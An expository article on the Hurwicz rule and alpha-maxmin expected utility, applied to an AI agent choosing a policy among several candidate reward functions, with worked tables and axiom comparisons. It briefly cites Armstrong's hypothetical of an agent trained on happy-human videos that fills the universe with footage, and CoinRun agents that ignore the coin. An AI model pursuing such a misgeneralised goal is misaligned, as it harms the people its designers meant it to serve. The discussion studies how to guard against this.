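# Alpha-Maxmin and the Hurwicz Rule: Setting an AI Agent's Degree of Pessimism under Reward Uncertainty

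## Choosing a policy when several reward functions fit the evidence

The Hurwicz rule is a method for choosing between actions without assigning probabilities to the possible states of the world. Leonid Hurwicz introduced it in a 1951 discussion paper for the Cowles Commission. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he intended it for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The chooser takes a weighted average of each action's worst and best possible results, using the same weights for every action, and picks the action with the highest average. The weight on the worst result, alpha, is a number from 0 to 1. When alpha is 1, only worst cases count, and the rule becomes maximin, which picks the action with the highest worst-case result. When alpha is 0, only best cases count. Economists later extended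 the rule to choosers who work with a set of probability assignments, and they call the extension alpha-maxmin expected utility.

An AI agent can face a version of Hurwicz's problem when its own goal is uncertain. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high total reward, and a reward function specifies how much reward each situation or action brings. Designers usually can't write down exactly the reward function they want, so they supply evidence about it, such as labels or demonstrations. Several reward functions, called candidate rewards, may fit that evidence equally well but disagree about situations the agent has not yet met. The agent must choose one policy, a complete way of acting, without knowing which candidate is right, and alpha is one way to set how pessimistic it should be in making that choice.

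### Where the candidates come from

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong traces the problem to model splintering, in which the features or concepts behind a goal break down because the world, or the agent's picture of it, has changed. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the old concept to the new situation. Sometimes this is trivial, as when a car comes in a new colour and is still a car. Sometimes the old concept can be extended in more than one way. Everyday talk of hot and cold days leads both to the physicist's temperature, a relation between energy and entropy, and to the neuroscience of how heat feels, and neither has a better claim to be what people meant all along. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer on the subject, uses the narrower term value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or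 a reward function.

Armstrong's standard case is an AI trained on videos of happy humans. "Make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" both fit the training data. The two goals give the same rewards as long as the agent can only look at videos, but once it can produce them, a powerful agent with the second goal might fill the universe with footage and neglect the people. Armstrong thinks the video goal will always fit the data best, because the training signal came from videos. The goal he wants, making humans happy, ranks somewhat lower in fit or simplicity, though far above wild hypotheses such as one that ties the reward to stock prices. He calls this a strong belief and says that he has not proved it.

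Armstrong and his colleagues built a small benchmark around the same idea. The training images show smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". When the system later meets images in which the face and word disagree, it has to produce several candidates for what its original reward could have meant. Listing the candidates can be difficult. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows a digit above a second copy of the same digit, and the system must separate zeros from ones. A person sees two clues, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any of hundreds, since any curve in either zero is enough to tell it from a one. Only new, unlabelled images can show which clues disagree in practice, so the list of candidates depends on what the agent meets later as well as on its training.

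Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why it can fail even with unlimited data. If two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour and the same sequences of events, the expert's record looks the same under both, so no estimator can use it to tell them apart. Such pairs are common, because adding a correction built from any function of the state to a reward function gives another that produces the same expert behaviour. The difference does not affect which policy is best while actions keep their usual consequences, but it can once those consequences change.

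Perfectly accurate labels leave a similar ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses a case in which an engineer trains an agent to predict labels that are all correct. The agent may learn to predict correct labels or to predict the labels the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code, where the engineer's judgement is no longer reliable.

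An ordinary trained agent does not hesitate when several goals fit its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, which fits both "go to crosses" and "go to red things". They then put 108 agents into mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Training had not constrained these choices, yet a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually counted for more than colour, and goals from a first round of training survived a second. These are small networks in toy mazes, so the ranking of shape over colour may not carry over to other systems. But the experiment does show that a network's biases and the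 order of its training can settle an ambiguous goal without anyone choosing the answer.

The same thing happens in CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents learn to get the coin, but when experimenters move it, the agents tend to ignore it and run to the right. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm that uses unlabelled data to find the different interpretations of the reward, and its developers used it to solve this problem.

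Once an agent has made its candidate reward functions explicit, Armstrong suggests that it could ask its designers which one they meant. This is clearly a good idea where possible, but the designers may be out of reach, and with concepts like temperature they may have no answer. He also suggests that the agent could maximise a conservative mix, for instance log(R1) + log(R2), where R1 is the reward for happy humans and R2 the reward for videos. If videos were cheap to make, an agent maximising the plain sum R1 + R2 would spend its whole budget on them. The logarithm falls steeply as a reward nears zero, so an agent maximising the mix has to attend to both rewards. If it divides a fixed budget between the two, and each reward is proportional to the money spent on it, the mix is highest at an even split, however cheap the videos are. Armstrong expects this to produce a great many videos and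 happy humans.

The mix is cautious, but it has no setting for how cautious. The Hurwicz rule does.

### Candidates as states of the world

Hurwicz's framework applies to reward uncertainty with very little change. In decision theory, an act is a function that assigns a value to each possible state of the world, and the chooser picks an act without knowing the true state. Here the candidate rewards serve as the states and the policies as the acts. The agent doesn't know which reward is the right standard, though it may know the facts about the world. If chance affects a policy's outcome, each candidate's value for the policy is already an expected value. Each policy therefore has a list of values, one from each candidate reward, called its value profile.

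Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the unknown reward. "The expert's policy is optimal" rules out every reward function under which some other policy would have done better, and "this sequence of events is no better than that one" rules out those that rank the first sequence higher. The reward functions that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and act as if it were the true reward. These methods give no reason to expect the choice to be good and no estimate of the loss if it is wrong.

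Take three candidates, each of which values policies on a scale from 0 to 100, and three policies with these value profiles:

| Policy | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Moderate | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Bold | 100 | 60 | 0 |

Hold back, the policy of doing little, has a mediocre score under all three candidate reward functions. Bold scores very high under Candidate 1 and zero under Candidate 3. Moderate lies between Hold back and Bold. The table makes the large assumption that a score of 40 means the same under every candidate. An agent that drew one candidate at random and trusted it would choose Bold if it drew Candidate 1 or 2, with no warning that Bold scores zero under Candidate 3.

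### Why not simply average?

The textbook approach to uncertainty is to assign each candidate reward function a probability of being the right one, called a credence, and choose the policy with the highest average reward, weighted by those credences. With a credence of one third in each candidate, Hold back averages 40, Moderate 50 and Bold just over 53, so Bold wins.

Giving each candidate a credence of one third makes the choice of policy depend on how the candidates are counted. Suppose Candidate 3 turns out to be two reward functions that differ in some detail but give all three policies the same values as before. Equal credences now put a quarter on each of the four candidates, so the old Candidate 3 counts double. The averages become 40 for Hold back, 45 for Moderate and 40 for Bold, so Moderate is now the best policy. The Hurwicz rule does not have this problem, since a duplicate changes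 neither a policy's worst value nor its best.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, ask whether all cydophines are abordites, two words they invented. Someone who has never heard the terms could say the probability is a half, or could assign a quarter to each of the four ways the two classes could be related, and both answers look neutral. Any probability is logically consistent, but in their view none is rational, because choosing one means pretending to know something. They apply this to a public health official who must decide on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and may cause others, at unknown rates. Inventing the rates and then optimising would be hard to defend to the parents.

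A defender of credences can reply that, unlike with cydophines, an AI agent has evidence about its candidates and can weigh it. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), the agent starts from a prior belief about what makes a reward model reasonable and infers a probability distribution over the reward models that match the familiar rewards. This is a serious alternative when there is some reason to trust the prior. But when candidates fit the data equally well, their relative credences depend entirely on the prior. Armstrong's example also shows how a natural prior can go wrong. If the video reading is the simplest and best-fitting explanation, an agent that sets its credences by fit and simplicity will give the most weight to an unintended reading.

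Decision theorists use the word ambiguity for uncertainty that an agent does not express as a single probability distribution. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys the theories that deal with it. An agent facing ambiguity might still be confident that Candidate 1 is more likely than Candidate 3, but have no basis for exact probabilities. Alpha-maxmin covers this case with its set of credences. Lazzati and Metelli have a feasible set but no distribution over it, and they give this as their reason for planning against the worst case.

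Gilboa and colleagues admit that giving up the single credence has a drawback, because worst-case choice violates the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms. Under this principle, if two acts give the same result in some states, that shared result should not affect which act the chooser prefers. The principle is hard to reject on its own merits. They conclude that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational, and that a chooser must weigh coherence against honesty about the evidence. When an agent's candidate reward functions fit the evidence equally well, the case for honesty seems strong, but that leaves open how much weight the worst case should get.

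### The thresholds for alpha

The Hurwicz rule gives each policy the score

alpha × (worst value) + (1 − alpha) × (best value).

Hold back's worst and best values are both 40, so it scores 40 for any alpha. Moderate scores 30 alpha + 70 (1 − alpha), or 70 − 40 alpha. Bold scores 100 − 100 alpha.

| Alpha | Hold back | Moderate | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 60 | 75 |
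| 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

Bold and Moderate tie where 100 − 100 alpha equals 70 − 40 alpha, which is at alpha = 0.5. Moderate and Hold back tie at 0.75. Bold therefore scores highest below 0.5, Moderate between 0.5 and 0.75, and Hold back above 0.75. Bold and Hold back also tie at 0.6, but Moderate scores higher there, at 46. If an agent's designer moved alpha from 0.45 to 0.8, the agent would switch from Bold to Hold back on the same evidence.

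Other cautious rules can favor a different policy than a high alpha does. Applying Armstrong's logarithms to the values in the table rules out Bold because of its zero and favors Moderate over Hold back. Lazzati and Metelli measure loss in planning as the shortfall from the best the agent could have achieved under a given candidate. Hold back can fall short by as much as 60, since Bold would have earned 100 under Candidate 1. Bold can fall short by 40 and Moderate by only 30, so minimizing the largest shortfall also favors Moderate. Maximin uses the values themselves and favors Hold back. Alpha expresses caution about ending up with little, not about missing out.

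From here on, alpha is always the weight on the worst case, so a higher alpha means more pessimism. Many textbooks do the reverse. Gray's university course slides, *Rules for Choice Under Ignorance*, multiply alpha by the best case, so 1 means complete optimism. The managerial economics notes *Uncertainty* do the same, and the open textbook *Decision theory* also ties alpha to optimism, calling it the "coefficient of realism". The specialist paper *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) is inconsistent, since its opening sentences put alpha on the worst case and the formula right after them puts it on the best. An alpha in the reversed convention equals 1 − alpha here. For example, an alpha of 0.8 on Gray's slides is 0.2 here and selects Bold. Without the conversion, 0.8 would select Hold back.

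## The Hurwicz rule and what it leaves out

Hurwicz's three-page note of February 1951 introduced a compromise between maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed, and maximax, which ranks policies by their best value alone. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, gives an example in which a compromise is attractive. One act is worth 4.8 at worst and 6 at best, and another is worth 4.7 at worst and 950 at best. Maximin picks the first act, which is better by 0.1 in the worst case but gives up a possible gain of 944. The Hurwicz rule picks the second act at every alpha below about 0.9999.

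Decision theorists usually compare the Hurwicz rule with two other rules: the equal-weight average, which they name after Pierre-Simon Laplace, and Leonard Savage's minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best available value. In the running example, Hold back is worth (40, 40, 40) under the three candidates, Moderate (70, 50, 30) and Bold (100, 60, 0). The rules score these policies as follows.

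| Rule | Hold back | Moderate | Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst value) | 40 | 30 | 0 | Hold back |
| Maximax (best value) | 40 | 70 | 100 | Bold |
| Hurwicz, alpha = 0.6 | 40 | 46 | 40 | Moderate |
| Equal-weight average | 40 | 50 | 53.3 | Bold |
| Minimax regret (largest shortfall, lower is better) | 60 | 30 | 40 | Moderate |

The Hurwicz rule at 0.6 and minimax regret both choose Moderate here, but they can disagree when the menu changes. Without Hold back, the best available value under Candidate 3 falls from 40 to 30. Bold's largest shortfall then drops to 30, the same as Moderate's, so the two tie under minimax regret. Their Hurwicz scores stay at 46 for Moderate and 40 for Bold, because each score depends only on the policy's own values.

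A bonus outside the agent's control can also change the choice under the Hurwicz rule, but not under averaging. Suppose every policy earns a bonus of 50 under Candidate 3. All three averages rise by the same amount, so Bold still wins, and the shortfalls don't change. But the Hurwicz scores at 0.6 become 60 for Hold back, 62 for Moderate and 70 for Bold, so the agent switches from Moderate to Bold. The bonus raises Bold's worst value by the full 50 but Moderate's by only 20, because Moderate's worst value now comes from Candidate 2. Anyone who thinks such a bonus should not affect the agent's choice has a reason to prefer averaging or minimax regret.

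### Why only the extremes count

Judging by Hurwicz's other notes of 1951, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* discusses, he cared less about this particular formula than about the whole class of rules that use only the best and worst values. He worked out a set of conditions for that class by the end of the year, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later helped him tidy up the result. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, wanted to capture complete ignorance, in which the chooser has no information that singles out any state and does not even start from a fixed list of states. For policies and candidate rewards, their four conditions are:

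1. Ordering: the agent ranks all policies, and adding or removing other policies does not change how any two compare.
2. Dominance: a policy that does at least as well as another under every candidate ranks at least as high, and a policy that does better under every candidate ranks higher.
3. Symmetry: swapping the candidates' labels changes nothing.
4. Merging: if two candidates agree on the value of every policy under comparison, the agent can treat them as one candidate without changing the ranking.

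Together, these conditions make Bold's 60 under Candidate 2 irrelevant, though each looks mild. The policies (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 100) each have equal values under Candidates 2 and 3, so by merging the agent can compare (100, 0) with (0, 100) instead. Those two are the same profile with the labels swapped, so by symmetry they are equally good, and so are (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 100). Symmetry also makes (0, 100, 100) as good as (100, 100, 0). It follows that (100, 0, 0) and (100, 100, 0) are equally good, although their values under Candidate 2 are 0 and 100. Bold lies between them, at (100, 60, 0), so by dominance it can't rank below (100, 0, 0) or above (100, 100, 0), and it has to tie with both.

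The same argument works for any middle value and for longer lists of candidates, so the ranking can depend only on each policy's best and worst values. In the running example, those values all come from Candidates 1 and 3, so the agent could delete Candidate 2 without changing any Hurwicz score, even though Candidate 2 may be the right one.

Merging is the condition to question for anyone who dislikes this result. Eric Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks it captures complete ignorance better than any other condition, since dividing a state into substates shouldn't matter to someone who knows nothing about any of them. But the result does not depend on that exact formulation. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, dropped states altogether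 and described each action only by the set of consequences it might have. One of their two axioms requires consistent choices from larger and smaller menus. The other requires that if every consequence of one action is better than every consequence of another, the better action remains at least as good when both gain the same extra consequence. Again, only the best and worst consequences can matter, which excludes both the median and the equal-weight average.

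### Where a fixed alpha comes from

Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions don't determine how to weigh a policy's worst value against its best. For example, a rule that scores each policy by the square root of its worst value times its best meets all four conditions, as long as no value is negative. Under this rule, Hold back scores 40, Moderate about 46 and Bold 0. The Hurwicz formula would need an alpha of about 0.6 to match Moderate's score and 1 to match Bold's, so the weight on the worst case varies from policy to policy. A designer who accepts the four conditions is therefore committed to judging each policy by its worst and best values alone, but not to combining them with a single alpha.

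The conditions that do lead to a single alpha come from Milnor's *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND memorandum published in a book in 1954. As Maskin states the theorem, Milnor kept ordering, symmetry, merging and the part of dominance about policies that are better under every candidate. He added continuity, which stops tiny changes in the values from abruptly overturning a choice, and linearity. Under linearity, the choice stays the same if every value in the problem is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same number is added to every value. Only the Hurwicz rule, with some fixed alpha, meets all of these conditions.

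Under linearity, a single comparison fixes alpha for every pair of best and worst values. Suppose the agent judges a policy worth 100 at best and 0 at worst to be exactly as good as a certain 40, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.6. Multiplying all the values by 0.4 and adding 30 makes the uncertain policy worth 70 at best and 30 at worst, and the certain value 46. By linearity the two are still equally good, so Moderate, which has the same best and worst values, must be worth 46, its Hurwicz score at an alpha of 0.6.

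The square-root rule fails this test. If every value in the running example rises by 100, Hold back scores 140, Moderate about 149 and Bold about 141. Bold now ranks above Hold back instead of below it, although only the zero point of the scale has changed. This is a good argument for linearity when the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary, but a weaker one when zero marks a real difference, such as the line between gaining and losing.

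In *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone for whom that line matters. When one option pays $10,000 or $900,000 and another either loses $10,000 or pays $1 million, this person takes the option with no possible loss. But when one option pays $10,000 or $12,000 and another pays $8,000 or $20,000, the same person takes the one with the lower worst case, because so little is at stake. Both choices seem reasonable, but no fixed alpha produces them if dollars measure value, since the first choice needs an alpha above 0.83 and the second needs one below 0.8. A weight that depends on the stakes could fit both, and Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions permit that.

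Linearity also requires utilities that measure more than the order of outcomes. Maskin finds it a little odd to build a theory without probabilities on von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which measure the strength of a preference by the gambles a person would accept. If utilities only rank outcomes, the theorem about best and worst values still holds, but Milnor's theorem about a fixed alpha does not. If an agent's candidates only ranked policies, each policy would still have a best and a worst case, but the agent could not meaningfully average them.

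If convexity replaces linearity, Milnor's conditions lead to maximin. Convexity means that an agent indifferent between two policies will also accept one whose values lie halfway between theirs. The policies (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 0) tie at every alpha. The policy halfway between them, (0, 50, 50), has the same worst value but half the best value, so it scores lower unless alpha is 1. Because an agent with a lower alpha will sometimes reject a hedge between two policies it likes equally, a designer who wants it to accept every such hedge has to give up adjustable pessimism.

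### Copies of a candidate

Merging matters because an agent may generate its own list of candidates. Armstrong's digit classifier could have relied on any of hundreds of clues, and a system that listed them might easily produce one version of Candidate 1 and many of Candidate 3. With two versions of Candidate 3, the equal-weight average selects Moderate instead of Bold. With five, it selects Hold back, which scores 40, compared with about 39 for Moderate and about 23 for Bold. The average can therefore select any of the three policies, depending on how finely one reading of the reward is divided, while the Hurwicz scores stay the same.

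A real list is more likely to contain near-copies than exact copies. Adding a near-copy doesn't change a policy's Hurwicz score if the value it assigns the policy is within the existing range, and changes the score only slightly if the value is slightly outside. For example, adding a version of Candidate 3 that values Bold at −1 instead of 0 lowers Bold's score by alpha, which is at most one point. But a single new candidate far outside the range can still change which policy the rule chooses.

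The Hurwicz rule is closer to using probabilities than it seems. At alpha = 0.6, the agent scores Bold and Moderate as if it had a credence of 0.6 in Candidate 3, 0.4 in Candidate 1 and zero in Candidate 2. It would score a policy worth (0, 60, 100) as if it had a credence of 0.6 in Candidate 1 and 0.4 in Candidate 3, so no single set of credences accounts for all the scores. The connection is closer when the agent knows only that each value lies in some interval. *The Hurwicz Decision Rule's Relationship to Decision Making* reports in its abstract that using the rule on an interval is equivalent to maximising expected value under a triangle or beta distribution over that interval. It questions whether decisions based on intervals really assume less than decisions based on probabilities. This weakens the claim that a Hurwicz agent is simply being honest about its ignorance, though the rule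 keeps its advantage over averaging when a list contains copies.

### Ties and dominated policies

An agent that ignores copies also ignores how many candidates favour a policy. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and one policy is worth 100 under a single candidate and 0 under the other 99. A second policy is worth 0 under that candidate and 100 under the other 99. Both score 100 − 100 alpha, so they tie at every alpha, although their averages are 1 and 99. The tie is defensible if the 99 candidates are near-copies of one reading, but very hard to accept if they are separate readings, each with its own support in the evidence.

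Gaspars-Wieloch (2013), in *Modifications of the Hurwicz's decision rule*, gives an investment example in which the project that is best in four scenarios out of five never ranks first under the Hurwicz rule, at any alpha. That project earns $9.5 million in those four scenarios and $1 million in the fifth. A second project earns $10 million in the fifth scenario and $1 million in the others. A third earns between $2 million and $5 million in every scenario. The second project ranks first until alpha reaches about 0.83, and the third ranks first after that. Gaspars-Wieloch suggests keeping the original rule for problems in which good and bad results are about equally common, or in which the chooser knows only an interval.

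The proposed replacement averages several of the best results and several of the worst before applying alpha. The number of results in each average depends on alpha and the number of scenarios. With five scenarios and alpha at either 0.3 or 0.7, each average includes two results, and the project that does well in four scenarios wins easily. But because this method counts scenarios, adding copies of a scenario can again affect the result.

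Ignoring middle values is a problem even with three candidates. One policy weakly dominates another if it is at least as good under every candidate and better under at least one. A policy worth (100, 50, 0) weakly dominates one worth (100, 40, 0), yet the two get the same Hurwicz score at every alpha. A Hurwicz agent therefore has no reason to collect the extra 10 under Candidate 2, even when doing so loses nothing under the other two.

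One repair is to find the policies with the highest score and discard any that another policy weakly dominates. This works well for a single choice from a full menu, but the resulting indifference is not transitive. The agent now prefers (100, 50, 0) to (100, 40, 0), but it is indifferent between (0, 100, 50) and each of them, since the scores tie and neither policy in the pair dominates the other. If the agent is willing to swap between policies it ranks equally, it could go from (100, 50, 0) to (0, 100, 50) and then to (100, 40, 0), ending up with a policy it ranks below the one it started with.

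Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, concluded that reasonable criteria for complete ignorance must involve this kind of intransitive indifference. Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, also allowed it, but required strict preferences to be transitive. They kept a strong version of dominance and the condition that copies don't matter, and added Savage's independence and insensitivity to scale. Only three criteria met all their requirements: a protective criterion, its opposite, which they call hazardous, and a neutral one that combines the two. This is a significant drawback for a designer who wants to adjust pessimism, because none of the three has an alpha.

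A tie-breaking rule doesn't help when the scores differ slightly. A policy worth (100, 95, 0) loses to one worth (101, 2, 1) by exactly one point at every alpha, because the second policy's best and worst values are each one point higher. The agent gives up 93 points under Candidate 2 to gain one point under each of the others.

### Weighting every rank

In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew responds by giving every rank a weight. The agent sorts each policy's values from worst to best, multiplies each value by the weight for its rank, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1 and are the same for every policy. With three candidates, the ordinary Hurwicz rule sets the middle weight to zero, and the equal-weight average sets every weight to one third.

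With weights of 0.5 for the worst value, 0.2 for the middle and 0.3 for the best, Hold back scores 40, Moderate 46 and Bold 42. The policy worth (100, 50, 0) beats (100, 40, 0) by two points, and (100, 95, 0) scores 49 against about 31 for (101, 2, 1). If every weight is positive, a weakly dominated policy always scores lower than the policy that dominates it. For the same reason, in the example with 100 candidates, the policy that is good under 99 of them beats its mirror image.

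Pettigrew's axioms include dominance, continuity and linearity, but replace merging with a condition called summation. If policies A and B tie, and C and D tie, then the sum of A and C must tie with the sum of B and D. Summation needs to be limited to policies that rank the candidates in the same order, because otherwise it would force equal weights. By symmetry, (100, 0) ties with (0, 100), and adding (0, 100) to both gives (100, 100) and (0, 200). If those tied as well, a certain 100 would be as good as a policy worth either 0 or 200, leaving no room for pessimism.

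The generalised criterion brings back the sensitivity to copies. With two candidates, the policies (100, 0) and (0, 100) tie. If Candidate 2 has an exact copy, the policies become (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 100), and the second scores higher by 100 times the middle weight, or 20 points if that weight is 0.2. The middle weight also makes (100, 50, 0) better than (100, 40, 0), so a designer can't keep one effect without the other.

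Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proved that this conflict is general. No rule can be transitive, symmetric between states, unaffected by additional options or copies of states, and prefer every weakly dominating option. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate weak dominance. Minimax regret violates weak dominance and is affected by additional options. Leximin, which compares worst values, then second-worst values and so on, is affected by copies. Gustafsson concludes that sensitivity to copies can't be a decisive objection to averaging, since it would rule out every plausible alternative too.

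That conclusion seems too quick for an agent whose candidate rewards are generated by software. Sensitivity to copies is unlikely to matter when a person has written down a few well-separated states, but it is a serious worry when software may list the same reading once or 500 times. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, and admits that this would probably produce an enormous number of states. Applied to candidate rewards, this test would merge the exact copies but keep all the near-copies.

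Schwarz raises a further problem in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. Someone who has seen 1,000 black ravens should expect the next one to be black, but giving each possible colour equal weight would favour betting against black, because there are more ways for a raven to be some other colour. Schwarz thinks a better version might give two states equal weight only when the evidence is neutral between them. However, an agent that can make that judgement is already assigning credences.

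The generalised criterion may be closer to a credence-based rule than it looks. Schwarz points out that it satisfies the same conditions as a rule that starts from equal credences and then adjusts the weights for risk, and that Pettigrew's conditions do not explain why one is better than the other. For any fixed list of candidates, positive rank weights can always be rewritten as equal credences adjusted for risk. The criterion also has far more settings than the ordinary Hurwicz rule, which needs only alpha. With 100 candidates, there are 99 weights to choose, and adding a candidate means choosing them again.

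Schwarz's main complaint about both the original rule and the generalised one is that, by symmetry, a far-fetched state counts as much as a sensible one, even if the agent has good reason to take the far-fetched state less seriously. In Armstrong's example, a reward tied to stock prices would count as much as one tied to human happiness. Alpha-maxmin can avoid this, since its set of credences can give the stock-price reward very little weight.

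## Alpha-maxmin over a set of credences, and its axioms

Alpha-maxmin expected utility, or alpha-MEU, lets an agent take some candidate rewards less seriously than others. The agent starts from a prior set, which is the set of credences it treats as admissible, and works out each policy's expected value under every credence in the set. The policy's score is

alpha × (lowest expected value) + (1 − alpha) × (highest expected value).

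In symbols, if P is the prior set and E_p(f) is the expected value of policy f under credence p, the score is

V(f) = α min E_p(f) + (1 − α) max E_p(f),

where p ranges over P. Economists usually assume that P is closed and convex. A closed set includes its own boundary, so a lowest and a highest expected value always exist. A convex set contains every average of any two credences in it. This costs nothing here, since averaging two credences gives an expected value between the two original ones and so never moves the lowest or the highest.

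Suppose the evidence leaves the agent with a credence of 0.2 to 0.5 in Candidate 1 and 0.1 to 0.4 in Candidate 3, with the rest in Candidate 2.

| Policy | Value profile | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | (40, 40, 40) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Moderate | (70, 50, 30) | 46 | 58 | 58 − 12 alpha |
| Bold | (100, 60, 0) | 44 | 74 | 74 − 30 alpha |

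Moderate and Bold both do worst when the three credences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and best when they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Bold scores highest until alpha reaches about 0.89, and Moderate after that. Hold back never scores highest, because the other two are worth more than 40 even at their lowest. An agent with an alpha of 0.8 chose Hold back under the Hurwicz rule, but it chooses Bold with these limits on its credences.

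The Hurwicz rule is the special case of alpha-maxmin in which the prior set contains every possible credence. The set then includes a credence that puts all its weight on the candidate under which a policy does worst, and another that puts it all on the candidate under which the policy does best, so the lowest and highest expected values are the policy's worst and best values. If the prior set contains a single credence, the lowest and highest expected values are equal, so alpha has no effect and the rule reduces to ordinary expected value. When alpha is 1, only the lowest expected value counts, and the rule is maxmin expected utility. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives axioms for this rule.

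### Shrinking the full set towards one credence

A designer may have a best guess about the credences without trusting it completely. One way to build a prior set from such a guess is to let the agent keep a fraction 1 − δ of its credence where the guess puts it and move the remaining fraction δ anywhere. If ν is the guess, the prior set consists of every credence of the form

(1 − δ) × ν + δ × q,

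where q can be any credence at all. Geometrically, this is the full set of credences shrunk towards ν. Economists call this the neo-additive case, and Hartmann and Baccelli (2025), in *Obvious representations*, explain that "neo" stands for "non-extreme outcome". Alain Chateauneuf, Jürgen Eichberger and Simon Grant gave it axioms in 2007.

The ν part is the same for every credence in the set, so the lowest expected value comes from putting all of q on the policy's worst candidate, and the highest from putting it all on the best. The alpha-MEU score therefore simplifies to

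(1 − δ) × (expected value under ν) + δ × (Hurwicz score).

Let ν give each candidate a credence of one third, and let δ be 0.5, so that each candidate's credence can be anything from one sixth to two thirds. Hold back still scores 40. Moderate has an expected value of 50 and a Hurwicz score of 70 − 40 alpha, so it scores 60 − 20 alpha. Bold scores about 76.7 − 50 alpha. Other values of δ give these ranges of alpha:

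| δ | Bold scores highest | Moderate scores highest | Hold back scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hurwicz rule) | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| 0.75 | below 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| 0.5 | below 0.56 | above 0.56 | never (ties at 1) |
| 0.25 | below 0.67 | above 0.67 | never |
| 0.1 | at every alpha below 1 | never (ties at 1) | never |

An agent with a δ of 0.1 trusts its guess so much that no amount of pessimism changes its choice. With a δ of 0.5, it doesn't strictly prefer Hold back even at an alpha of 1.

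This version of the rule addresses several objections to the Hurwicz rule. Middle values now count, so at δ = 0.5 the policy worth (100, 50, 0) beats (100, 40, 0) by about 1.7 points, and (100, 95, 0) beats (101, 2, 1) by almost 15. Copies of a candidate cause no problem as long as the agent splits the candidate's credence among them, but it has to recognise them as copies, which was also a difficulty for averaging.

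Far-fetched candidates remain a problem because the neo-additive prior set allows a credence of up to δ even for a reward to which ν gives zero credence, such as one tied to stock prices. If the stock-price reward values Bold at −1,000, adding it to the list lowers Bold's score by 60 points, even with δ at only 0.1 and alpha at 0.6. To prevent this, a designer needs a prior set with an explicit ceiling on the stock-price reward, like the ceiling of 0.4 on Candidate 3 in the earlier example.

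### What pessimism implies about hedging

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern mixtures of policies. A mixture is a policy that uses a random device, such as a coin toss, to decide which of two other policies to follow. Because each candidate's value for a policy is already an expected value, each candidate values a fifty-fifty mixture at the average of its values for the two policies. In plain words, and following the clear list in Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, the axioms are:

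1. Weak order: the agent can compare any two policies, and its ranking is transitive.
2. Certainty independence: mixing two policies with the same guaranteed value, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then mixing f with a small enough amount of h still gives something better than g, and mixing h with a small enough amount of f still gives something worse.
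4. Monotonicity: a policy that is at least as good as another under every candidate ranks at least as high.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if f ranks at least as high as g, so does any mixture of the two.
6. Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all policies.

An agent satisfies the first five axioms exactly when it ranks policies by their lowest expected value over some set of priors. The sixth makes this set unique. The theorem derives the set from the agent's preferences, so the agent need not start with one.

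Certainty independence plays the same role as Milnor's linearity, because mixing with a guaranteed value only rescales and shifts a policy's values. If the condition held for mixtures with every policy, the agent would have to maximise expected value under a single credence. Gilboa and Schmeidler require it only for mixtures with guaranteed values, because mixing with an uncertain policy can hedge and mixing with a guaranteed value can't.

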